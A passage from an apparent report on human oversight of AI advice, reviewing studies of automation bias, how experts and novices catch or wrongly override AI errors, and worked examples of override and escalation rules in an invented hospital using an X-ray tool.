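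A study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, found no such advantage for experts. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed how 22 doctors, four of whom they classed as experts, judged 96 videos from inside the gullet with and without a real AI system. When a doctor had the right answer and the AI then gave the wrong one, experts abandoned their answer in 5 of 18 cases (28%) and non-experts in 15 of 52 (29%).

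The largest difference between more and less experienced people comes from the weakest evidence. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested 21 clinicians with a tool that underlines behaviours in a child's notes that match the criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training made four of six decisions correctly (67%), while those still in training made none of four correctly (0%). With so few decisions, a single correct answer from a trainee would have raised the trainees' score to 25%.

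The tool's wrong suggestions also concerned only two children, and the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one child's notes saying that the child had autism. The tool suggested otherwise. Clinicians made six decisions on that case with the tool's help, and four were wrong, including two by fully trained clinicians.

The table shows the percentage of correct final decisions in each study after people saw the AI's advice. The figures for Barrett's oesophagus come from adding up the decisions that Roser and colleagues list.

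| Study | Less and more experienced groups | AI wrong: less experienced | AI wrong: more experienced | AI right: less experienced | AI right: more experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists | 20% | 46% | 80% | 82% |
| Hedman and colleagues | Students and doctors with 11 or more years | 17% | 36% | 83% | 87% |
| Rainey and colleagues | Student and qualified radiographers | 49% | 64% | 57% | 65% |
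| Roser and colleagues | Non-experts and experts | 37% | 33% | 81% | 81% |
| Leroy and colleagues | In training and fully trained | 0% | 67% | 69% | 56% |

### Knowing the answer and standing by it

Experienced people can do better when AI advice is wrong because they may be more likely to know the right answer before they see the advice, or more likely to stick to it afterwards. The studies that recorded a first answer suggest that knowing the answer beforehand matters more.

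In the eardrum study, the most experienced doctors led the students on the three misleading photographs by 21 points before seeing the AI's advice and by 19 points afterwards, so their whole advantage existed before the AI had any influence. Among the radiographers, a lead of about 10 points grew to about 15 after the advice, so roughly two-thirds of the final lead came from better unaided reading.

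The Barrett's study fits the same pattern, because its experts were no more accurate than its non-experts when working without help on the cases the AI got wrong. The experts answered 43% of those cases correctly, and the non-experts 46%. The two groups also scored about the same with the AI's advice.

In the hospital, then, a consultant's protection against wrong AI advice comes largely from being able to read X-rays. A reminder to be sceptical may help a doctor who has already formed a view of the image. A junior doctor who cannot tell a shadow from a rib has no such view, and more scepticism may simply lead her to reject more results at random, including correct ones.

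### Do experts reject more good advice?

Experts' independence might also lead them to overrule the AI when it is right. Roser and colleagues report that experts in their study were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a correct answer to an incorrect one even though the AI was right. They suggest that experienced examiners prefer their own judgement.

Their table of decisions gives this claim little support. Experts and non-experts had practically the same false override rate. When the AI was right, experts ended with the wrong answer in 46 of 240 cases (19.2%) and non-experts in 119 of 640 (18.6%).

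Roser and colleagues report a difference between experts and non-experts in the decisions they changed after correct advice. Five of the experts' 21 changes went from right to wrong, compared with six of the non-experts' 76. The study had only four experts, so one doctor's habits could account for the whole effect.

The evidence that experts are less likely to accept a correction is slightly stronger. When they started with the wrong answer and the AI offered the right one, experts accepted it in 16 of 57 cases (28%), compared with 70 of 183 (38%) for non-experts. But this gap could easily be chance. Experts were also right slightly more often to begin with, which is why the two groups finished with about the same accuracy.

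The other studies found effects in different directions. In the autism study, when the tool was right, fully trained clinicians decided correctly in 9 of 16 cases and trainees in 11 of 16. In the eardrum study, the most experienced doctors were more willing to accept a correction, keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice about 40% of the time, compared with about 52% for students.

Rejecting good advice was still the bigger problem for both groups in the Barrett's study. Examiners made 165 wrong decisions when the AI was right, but changed only 20 correct answers to wrong ones after wrong advice. The AI alone was right in 85% of cases, and examiners using it were right in about 74%. When the researchers later asked examiners why they had disregarded the AI, they often could not give a specific reason except that it "did not feel right".

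Rejecting a system's correct output can be as deadly as trusting a wrong one. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

### Teachers who could see the right grade

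The clinical studies measure two abilities together, judging the case and overruling the machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed most of the difficulty of judging by showing each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work with a list stating which of its five answers were correct. The work carried a grade of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave the grade she thought the work deserved.

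Some teachers graded five answers of which four were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggested grade was too harsh. Others graded five answers of which only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggested grade was too lenient. The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one.

After seeing a harsh grade from a colleague, teachers missed the fair grade by about 1.4 points on average. When the same grade was labeled as coming from an AI, the error was 0.3 points (22%) larger, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers. The label made no significant difference when the grade was lenient.

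The extra deference to a harsh AI was clearest among teachers whom a school might choose to oversee it:

- Those younger than 51 (0.46 points).
- Those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44 points).
- Those who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49 points).

The effect was also large among humanities teachers, at 0.53 points. It was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those less confident with technology, and those teaching science and mathematics. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

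These comparisons between groups are less certain than the main result, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the two groups really differing. Goulas and colleagues urge caution because some of the ranges of uncertainty overlap. The effect within each group is also a comparison between an AI and a colleague, so although the AI label swayed the younger teachers more, they did not necessarily grade worse overall.

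The experiment suggests that qualified people can still oversee AI poorly. The teachers had the subject knowledge and the list of correct answers, yet they left about half of the three-point error in place even when it came from a colleague. More task expertise would have helped them little, because they only had to count the correct answers to work out the fair grade. Confidence with technology didn't make up for not knowing the system either, since nobody had told them anything about how this particular grader behaved.

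Teachers who rated the harsh AI as more competent also tended to change its grade less. Goulas and colleagues treat this as a clue to the cause, not proof, because they asked about competence only after the teachers had given their grades.

### Physicians who could have learned from results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians start by trusting a faulty AI system and correct their view as the results come in. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

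The classification was worthless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians still treated 89% of the patients with the favourable label and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

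The physicians' choices helped hide the error. Because they gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. Someone who looked only at who got better would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, they had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

In the second experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. A different set of 118 physicians still treated 78% of the patients with the favourable label and 37% of the others, and rated the drug at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second.

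Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public in an earlier study. The two experiments with physicians included no novices for comparison, so they cannot show that medical training made no difference. Because the disease was invented, the physicians also had no medical knowledge to check the AI against, and following a label may have been reasonable when they knew nothing else. But that does not explain why their final ratings differed so much from the results they had seen.

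The experiments are most relevant to system knowledge. An overseer can gain it only if she sees evidence of where the AI fails, and how much she relies on the AI may affect which evidence she sees. If a night doctor in the invented hospital sends home every patient with a "no finding" result, she may never hear about the patients whose findings the tool missed. After six months on the job, she would then be more comfortable with the tool without having learned where it goes wrong.

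### General knowledge of AI

An organisation could also look for overseers who know about AI in general. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received a suggestion, right or wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst before they could change their answer.

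Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI from quiz questions, familiarity with the subject and experience of using or programming software. Their model estimates that people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with more background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

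The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than it looks, because it includes every change of answer, even when someone used the AI well by switching after correct advice. A low rate of switching does not by itself indicate good judgement, because people who kept their answers may have rejected good advice.

A further analysis separated helpful changes from harmful ones. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, about half of the changes were helpful when their AI background was low, compared with nearly 70% when it was high. This suggests that knowing about AI helped some people choose when to follow it. However, few participants were highly knowledgeable, as only 25 of more than 9,000 answered both quiz questions perfectly.

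How often participants changed their answer after AI advice also varied with their skill at the task. Those who got every practice aircraft right did so 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets' trust in the AI matched the quality of its advice more closely. All cadets receive some teaching about AI and about decisions with serious consequences. The researchers think this probably helped but say they cannot prove it.

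Other explanations are possible. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took part in May 2025, about two years or more after the public did. By then, many people had used AI chatbots and seen them make mistakes. General instruction in AI is also not a complete defence against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a trial in which such advice still misled physicians trained in AI.

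### Which expertise helps against which errors

Task expertise gives the most consistent protection against wrong AI advice, and it works when a skilled person can see the error in the material she is reviewing. A radiologist who knows what a suspicious mammogram looks like can check the AI's suggestion against the image. In the experiment with the invented disease, years of medical practice gave participants no similar basis for checking the advice.

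Task expertise does much less to prevent errors that people make because they don't use what they know. The teachers could have counted the correct answers, and many of the very experienced radiologists presumably had the skill to rate correctly the mammograms they got wrong. A hospital's risk table therefore still needs to list automation bias for consultants, even though they are experts.

There is less evidence on errors of omission. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer, but does not report how the drop varied with experience. Roser and colleagues found that doctors relied too much on the AI both when it raised a false alarm and when it missed disease, with no significant difference between experts and non-experts.

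Rainey and colleagues found a hint that novices are more at risk when an examination shows an abnormality. On those examinations, the qualified radiographers' accuracy rose from 68% to 85% with the AI's help, while the students' fell from 63% to 60%. These figures include cases where the AI was right, so they don't isolate the effect of its misses.

The biggest gap is in system knowledge. None of these experiments compared people who knew a particular tool's weak points with people who did not, and several had no real tool to know about. The results therefore cannot show whether knowing about the portable X-rays helps the invented hospital's junior doctors catch errors.

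### How far the results carry over

The AI advice in the experiments was wrong far more often than most organisations would accept in a working system. It was wrong on 30% of the last 40 mammograms, 14% of the eardrums, 43% of the arm and hand examinations and about 15% of the decisions on Barrett's oesophagus. If the hospital's tool were wrong on 2% of X-rays, a night doctor who sees 15 a shift would meet an error about once every three or four shifts. The radiologists in the mammogram study met 12 errors in 40 images.

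When an AI makes fewer errors, it causes less harm overall, but overseers may catch a smaller share of those errors. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The catch rates in the table above could therefore be higher than overseers would achieve with an accurate tool in daily use.

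They also don't show whether a tool does more good than harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, and a later analysis found no loss of specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared. Wrong suggestions may have misled some of the radiologists too, but the gains from correct suggestions outweighed any such losses in detection.

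Another problem is that researchers who simulate an AI's advice choose where it will be wrong, and their choices may not resemble a real system's mistakes. In the eardrum experiment, the misleading advice came on three unusually difficult cases, which participants got right only 41% of the time without help, compared with 67% for the others. The harsh grade in the teachers' experiment, by contrast, was an error that anyone could check. A real tool will make both kinds of mistake, and neither experiment shows how common each will be.

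The expert groups are often tiny. Four doctors made all the expert decisions on Barrett's oesophagus. The 34 most experienced doctors in the eardrum study made only about 100 decisions on misleading photographs, all of them about the same three eardrums.

Experience is also a loose measure of skill. In the Barrett's oesophagus study, the experts had practised for an average of 15 years and judged 71% of cases correctly without AI, while the non-experts had practised for an average of 10 years and judged 68% correctly. In the autism study, fully trained clinicians and trainees were almost equally accurate without the tool (68% and 65%). Hedman and colleagues counted years of clinical work, but clinicians may have examined very few ears in that time. If a study finds no benefit from expertise, its experts may not have been much better at the task than its non-experts. The hospital would learn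 more by measuring how well its own doctors read X-rays without the tool than by counting their years of service.

The experiments also differed from work on a ward. Many of the radiographers and students looked at the X-rays on a phone, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. Other studies share this problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, found that most measured short-term performance on a task, while relatively few looked at what happened to patients.

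In the studies of eardrums, arm and hand X-rays, and aircraft, participants gave an answer before seeing any advice, so they had their own judgement to compare with the AI's. The same was true in the part of the Barrett's study that tracked changed decisions. In the invented hospital, the tool's result appears beside the X-ray from the start, so a busy doctor may read "no finding" before she has formed an opinion.

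## Deciding who may override the AI and who should escalate

Experienced people tend to catch more of an AI's errors, but every overseer also rejects some correct results. The invented hospital needs to consider both rates when deciding which doctors may overrule its X-ray tool. A good tool is right far more often than it is wrong, so even a slight tendency to reject correct results can add more errors than the overseer removes. A doctor who isn't accurate enough to overrule the tool can still help through *escalation*, which means passing a doubtful case to a more qualified person.

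### When overriding improves the result

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the overseer's catch rate and f her false override rate. Out of N results, the AI gets eN wrong, and she corrects c × eN of them. It gets (1 − e)N right, and she spoils f × (1 − e)N of those. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, her overrides help only when she corrects more results than she spoils:

c × e > f × (1 − e), which is the same as c/f > (1 − e)/e

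Suppose the hospital's tool reads 2,000 X-rays and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 5%. The right-hand side is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so an overseer has to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong result as a correct one.

In an invented example, an AI tool gets 100 of 2,000 results wrong. A consultant catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct results, so the ratio of her catch rate to her false override rate is 30. She corrects 60 errors, misses 40 and spoils 38 correct results, which leaves 78 errors. A junior doctor who catches 25% and wrongly overrides 8% has a ratio of about 3. The junior doctor corrects 25 errors but spoils 152 correct results, which leaves 227 errors, more than twice as many as the tool makes alone.

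In other words, an overseer passes the test if more than half of their overrides are right. The consultant passes, with 60 of 98 overrides right (61%), and the junior doctor fails, with 25 of 177 (14%).

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors diagnose 100 images of eardrums, first alone and three months later with a real AI system. When doctors had originally disagreed with the AI and still rejected its answer, professors were right in 11 of 26 cases (42%), senior residents in 14 of 30 (47%) and junior residents in 8 of 48 (17%). The AI alone was right on 95% of the images. With its help, all three groups improved greatly but remained less accurate than the AI alone, with professors at 90%, senior residents at 94% and junior residents at 87%.

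The doctors' overrides were slightly less harmful than these shares suggest. There were three possible diagnoses, so some wrong overrides replaced an answer that was already wrong. The study included only three professors, and it left out images on which two specialists had disagreed, so it may have lacked the hard cases where a doctor's judgement matters most.

Telling the junior doctor to override only when she is sure would not be enough, because a stricter overseer makes fewer false overrides but also catches fewer errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats accepting advice as a signal detection problem, which distinguishes between a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong and her readiness to accept it. With the rates invented for the junior doctor, the standard version of this model predicts that cutting her false overrides from 8% to 1% would cut her catch rate from 25% to about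 6%. She would then correct about 6 errors and add 19.

### Letting the junior doctor escalate

Now suppose the junior doctor may only refer images to the consultant. She passes on the 177 she would have overruled, of which the tool got 25 wrong and 152 right. The consultant corrects 15 of the 25 (60%) and wrongly overrules the tool on about 3 of the 152 (2%). About 88 errors remain, 10 more than if the consultant had checked everything, but the consultant has looked at 177 images instead of 2,000.

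Escalation works here because two doctors must agree to change a result. If they judge independently, their ratios of roughly 3 and 30 multiply to about 94, well above the 19 they need. A junior doctor whose own overrides do harm can still help by choosing which images the consultant sees.

The calculation assumes a yes-or-no finding, so that rejecting a wrong result always produces the right one. It also assumes that the consultant is as accurate on referred images as on others, though referred images may be harder than average. If she caught only 30% of the errors among them, about 96 errors would remain, and if she caught fewer than about 12%, the referrals would do more harm than good.

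The hospital also has to hold a referred result until the consultant decides, so that the ward does not act on it too early.

### Better tools and costlier mistakes

If the tool's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the ratio an overseer needs rises from 19 to 99, so the consultant's ratio of 30 is no longer enough. She corrects 12 of the tool's 20 errors but spoils about 40 correct results, so even her overrides do harm. If she overrode the tool less readily, with a false override rate of 0.2%, the signal detection model predicts that she would still catch about 28% of its errors. That would leave about 18 errors in the final results, two fewer than the tool makes alone.

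The two kinds of mistake are seldom equally harmful, however. If a missed AI error does k times as much harm as a false override, the ratio needed becomes (1 − e)/(k × e). With k = 10 and the original 5% error rate, the ratio needed is only 1.9, so the junior doctor's overrides do more good than harm. The last column of the table counts each missed AI error as 10 and each false override as 1. All the figures are invented or calculated from the invented rates.

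| Who may change the tool's result | Errors left if the tool gets 5% wrong | Errors left if it gets 1% wrong | Cost at 5%, with missed errors counting ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Consultant | 78 | 48 | 438 |
| Junior doctor | 227 | 173 | 902 |
| Consultant, on the junior doctor's referral | 88 | 20 | 853 |

Escalating to the consultant prevents 149 false overrides but misses 10 errors that the junior doctor would have corrected. Escalation is therefore still better than letting her decide, unless a missed error does more than about 15 times as much harm as a false override.

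The consequences of a mistake also depend on what the tool reported. Wrongly accepting "no finding" may send a sick patient home, while wrongly rejecting it usually means an unnecessary check. When the tool reports a finding, these consequences are reversed. The hospital could therefore let night doctors change "no finding" to "finding" on their own but require a referral for the opposite change. It would first need to measure the three rates separately for each type of result.

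### How people and AI perform together

The arithmetic suggests that people will often make an accurate AI worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by pooling 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as the hospital's doctors do.

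Whether combining people with AI improved performance depended on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time in both, so to improve on it, participants had to correct its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they changed its right answers to wrong ones. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so their changes made the results worse than the AI's own answers. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either achieved separately. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust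 the AI.

The study of Barrett's oesophagus shows the same problem among doctors. Its AI was wrong in about 15% of cases, so the required ratio is 5.7. The decisions Roser and colleagues list give ratios of about 1.7 for experts and 2.0 for non-experts.

Newer AI has not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI only, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

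Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the improvement may be due to other features of those experiments. In their 2024 analysis, they had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a reliable gain.

Healthcare studies can give a more favorable impression because many leave out the comparison with AI alone. Strong and colleagues found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 of them also reported the AI's performance alone. A hospital that reads only the other 31 would learn whether the AI helps its doctors, but not whether its doctors improve on the AI's results.

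Overseers might do better if they could learn from their mistakes. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When the AI also explained its advice, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations with this feedback, although that estimate was uncertain, and to fall short by 0.31 without it. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so feedback may not have caused the difference. Many real overseers, including the hospital's night doctors, work without feedback.

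### Allowing overrides only where the AI is weak

The AI's error rate is an average, and an overseer needs a lower ratio on the kinds of cases where the AI is wrong more often. If the invented tool were wrong on 30% of portable X-rays, the ratio needed for those images would be 2.3. The junior doctor's ratio of about 3 would be enough, as long as her own rates were no worse on portable images.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a test in which an AI rater was right in 87.7% of cases and human raters in 75.1%. On the cases where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while human accuracy was 71.3%. Sending only those cases to people gave higher overall accuracy than using the AI or people alone.

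Good overrides depend on people forming their own judgement. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment with 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised participants' accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5 points and could easily have been chance. Even on these low-confidence questions, people who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

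### Adding a second reader

An organisation can also have two people check the same result, as the EU's AI Act requires for some biometric matches. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the usual argument for this. If one inspector finds 70% of faults, two who work independently should together find 91%, because both miss a fault only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time.

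False overrides accumulate in the same way, so the hospital has to decide what happens when its readers disagree. If either of two independent consultants could overrule the tool, they would catch 84% of its errors but wrongly override about 4% of its correct results. At the 5% error rate, 91 errors would remain, compared with 78 for one consultant. If both had to agree, they would catch only 36% of the tool's errors but wrongly override almost none of its correct results, leaving 65 errors.

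When missed errors count ten times as much, letting either consultant overrule the tool becomes the better choice. The weighted error total is then 235, compared with 641 if both have to agree.

Real readers may not be independent, and knowing that someone else is checking can make people try less hard. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system alongside other tasks. Those who worked in pairs each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair together did no better than one person. The loss disappeared when participants expected feedback on their individual performance.

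Cymek found less of a problem when people's only task was to search simulated mammograms for a rare letter. When neither partner saw the other's marks, pairs found 71% of the letters, compared with 40% for people working alone. In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a reliable partner, and they spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. In the last quarter of the test, the marks stopped, as if the partner had become tired, but pairs still found 67% of the letters.

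A busy emergency department is closer to the experiment with several tasks. If the hospital uses two doctors as readers, it should record each one's answer before she sees the other's, and tell each how she did.

### How escalation fails

Escalation can overload the experts who receive the cases. The best evidence comes from breast screening, where two people often read each mammogram and senior readers settle disagreements (arbitration). *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that replacing one reader with AI would cut initial readings by 46% but raise arbitration readings by 60%. Some services let radiographers do initial readings but not arbitration, so the extra work may not go to the people whose time is saved.

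How much AI increases arbitration depends heavily on the rule for referral. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from two London centres to compare AI with a human second reader. With AI, arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every decision to recall a woman for tests. Total reading time still fell by an estimated 40%.

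A heavier workload can also make experts less accurate. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants were worse at noticing failures when their workload was high. But experts can clear many false alarms quickly. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI flagged 1,345 extra cases for senior readers, who read about 90% of them at least as fast as a routine mammogram. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer.

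They may dismiss the real errors too. Arbitration in the London study raised the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%. But readers also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or whose cancer was found later. In some cases they had good reason to doubt the AI. Among the 84 women for whom specialists had recorded the cancer's location, it had marked the wrong place in 36, but only the right place in another 24. The hospital's consultant would also be tempted to dismiss real errors, because the tool is right on six of every seven images the junior doctor refers.

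Escalation also fails when everyone makes the same mistake. If a shadow is so faint that the tool, the junior doctor and the consultant would all miss it, nobody refers the image, and a referral would not help. But the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI systems did better than either alone because the people and the AI made different mistakes. A consultant who sees the tool's result and the junior doctor's opinion before looking at the image may lose some of that benefit.

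Finally, the junior doctor may not refer the case at all. Wiese, Kilty and Bennett (2018), in *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, reviewed 90 papers and found that, to protect their reputation and independence, trainees hold back from asking for help, and that they are reluctant to contact seniors at night. *Complications Rate and a Multidimensional Analysis of Their Causes of Tube Thoracostomy* includes interviews with doctors who had inserted chest drains outside working hours without calling a supervisor. One feared that the supervisor would be angry, another wanted to let the supervisor rest, and a third blamed professional pride. *Learning Out of Hours* cites a Singapore hospital study in which professional hierarchy influenced whether doctors and nurses escalated a deteriorating patient's case.

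The invented junior doctor, who reads 15 X-rays a night, should refer about four images every three nights. If embarrassment kept her from making a random half of those referrals, escalation would remove 6 errors per 2,000 images instead of 12. The "not sure" button in the hospital's risk table would help. If a rule also sent every doubtful portable X-ray to the consultant, she wouldn't have to justify the referral.

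The hospital also needs a rule for when no consultant answers. If a missed finding and an unnecessary check are equally harmful, the junior doctor should leave the tool's result in place, since her overrides do harm. If a missed finding is far more dangerous, she should treat a doubtful "no finding" as a possible finding until a consultant has read the image.

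## Designing the review of AI recommendations

A doctor in the invented hospital has to judge whether the X-ray tool's result is right before she can overrule it or, if she isn't allowed to, refer the image to a consultant. The hospital can make that judgment easier or harder by choosing what she sees, when she sees it and what she must do before she confirms the result. It could have her record her own reading before she sees the tool's result, explain that result to her, show her the tool's confidence level, or add a step that makes her stop and think.

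When people are more suspicious of the tool, they tend to catch more of its errors but also override more of its correct advice. Experiments are therefore most useful when they report how people responded to both right and wrong advice, though several report only one.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The hospital's tool displays its result beside the X-ray from the start, which Fogliato et al. (2022) call a one-step workflow. In a two-step workflow, the doctor records a provisional decision before the software shows the AI's answer. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees biases her later judgement towards it. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, a post on the blog behavioralengineer, describes how an anchored reviewer looks for a reason not to approve instead of asking what the evidence supports.

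Showing reviewers the AI's recommendation only after they have made their own judgment has had a small measured benefit so far. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI ratings, 30% of which the researchers had secretly shifted by one category. Radiologists followed a shifted rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and gave up a correct first impression for it in 33.9% when they saw it after their own reading.

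Among the least experienced radiologists, the rate was 41.7% with the AI first and 38.3% with their own reading first. Among the most experienced, it was 30.0% and 28.3%. Each group had only two people, so these differences amount to two cases and one case out of 60. The two rates also measure slightly different things, because the rate with the radiologist's own reading first leaves out cases where that first impression was already wrong.

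A larger trial found no advantage in having physicians judge a case before seeing the AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a chatbot based on GPT-4, an older language model. Those who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%, and those who worked out their own answers first averaged 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points. Years of experience made no significant difference.

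In this trial, however, the AI alone scored 87% and physicians without it scored 75%, so the physicians gained by following it. The overall scores do not show which order protects people better when the AI is wrong.

Judging first also created a problem, because the physicians pasted their answers into the chatbot before it produced its own list, which was meant to be independent. In a sample of 58 cases that Everett and colleagues checked, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. A hospital that asks physicians to judge first should keep their answers from the AI until it has finished.

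Judging first adds a modest amount of time. Physicians who did so took 688 seconds per case, and those who saw the AI first took 631. The gap grew from 57 to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six people who had not followed the instructions. X-rays are much quicker to read than these cases. If recording a reading took ten seconds, it would take the invented hospital's consultants about 17 minutes over 100 X-rays and a junior doctor two and a half minutes over 15.

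### When the first judgement is poor

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation helps only reviewers whose judgement was already correct. Suppose that, on the X-rays the invented tool gets wrong, a consultant reading alone would be right 80% of the time and a junior doctor 40%. When they can see the tool's result, they catch 60% and 25% of its errors, the rates assumed earlier. If judging first worked perfectly, neither would ever give up a correct reading. The consultant would then catch 80% of the errors and the junior doctor 40%, so the junior doctor would still confirm 60% of them.

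She might even confirm them with more confidence. The tool reports only whether the finding is present, so if she and the tool both misread an image, they give the same wrong answer. The tool's answer then looks to her like an independent second opinion that supports her own.

Standing by her first reading would also do harm when the tool is right. If she misreads 20% of those X-rays on her own, she would reject 20% of the tool's correct results instead of 8%. The ratio of her catch rate to her false override rate would fall from about 3 to 2, but it needs to be 19.

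People seem to stand by answers they feel sure of, and those answers are sometimes wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 27 participants answered questions and then saw an AI's answers. When the two answers differed, participants who had been more confident were less likely to switch (odds ratio 0.58), controlling for whether each answer was correct. Having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation may therefore help a consultant whose confidence is justified, but do little for a junior doctor who is unsure, or who is sure and wrong.

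The junior doctor's first reading could still be useful for flagging images. If the software sent the consultant every image on which she and the tool disagreed, the consultant would see 420 of 2,000 images and about 84 errors would remain. When the junior doctor chooses what to refer, the consultant sees 177 images and 88 errors remain.

### What explanations add

Developers add explanations so that a reviewer can check how the AI reached its answer. For images, the explanation is often a heatmap. In principle, a doctor who sees that the tool relied on the wrong part of the image will distrust its answer.

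*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how AI predictions affected the diagnoses made by 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read patients' notes, test results and chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patients' breathing failure. Each participant saw some predictions from a standard AI model and some from a systematically biased one. About half also saw image-based explanations.

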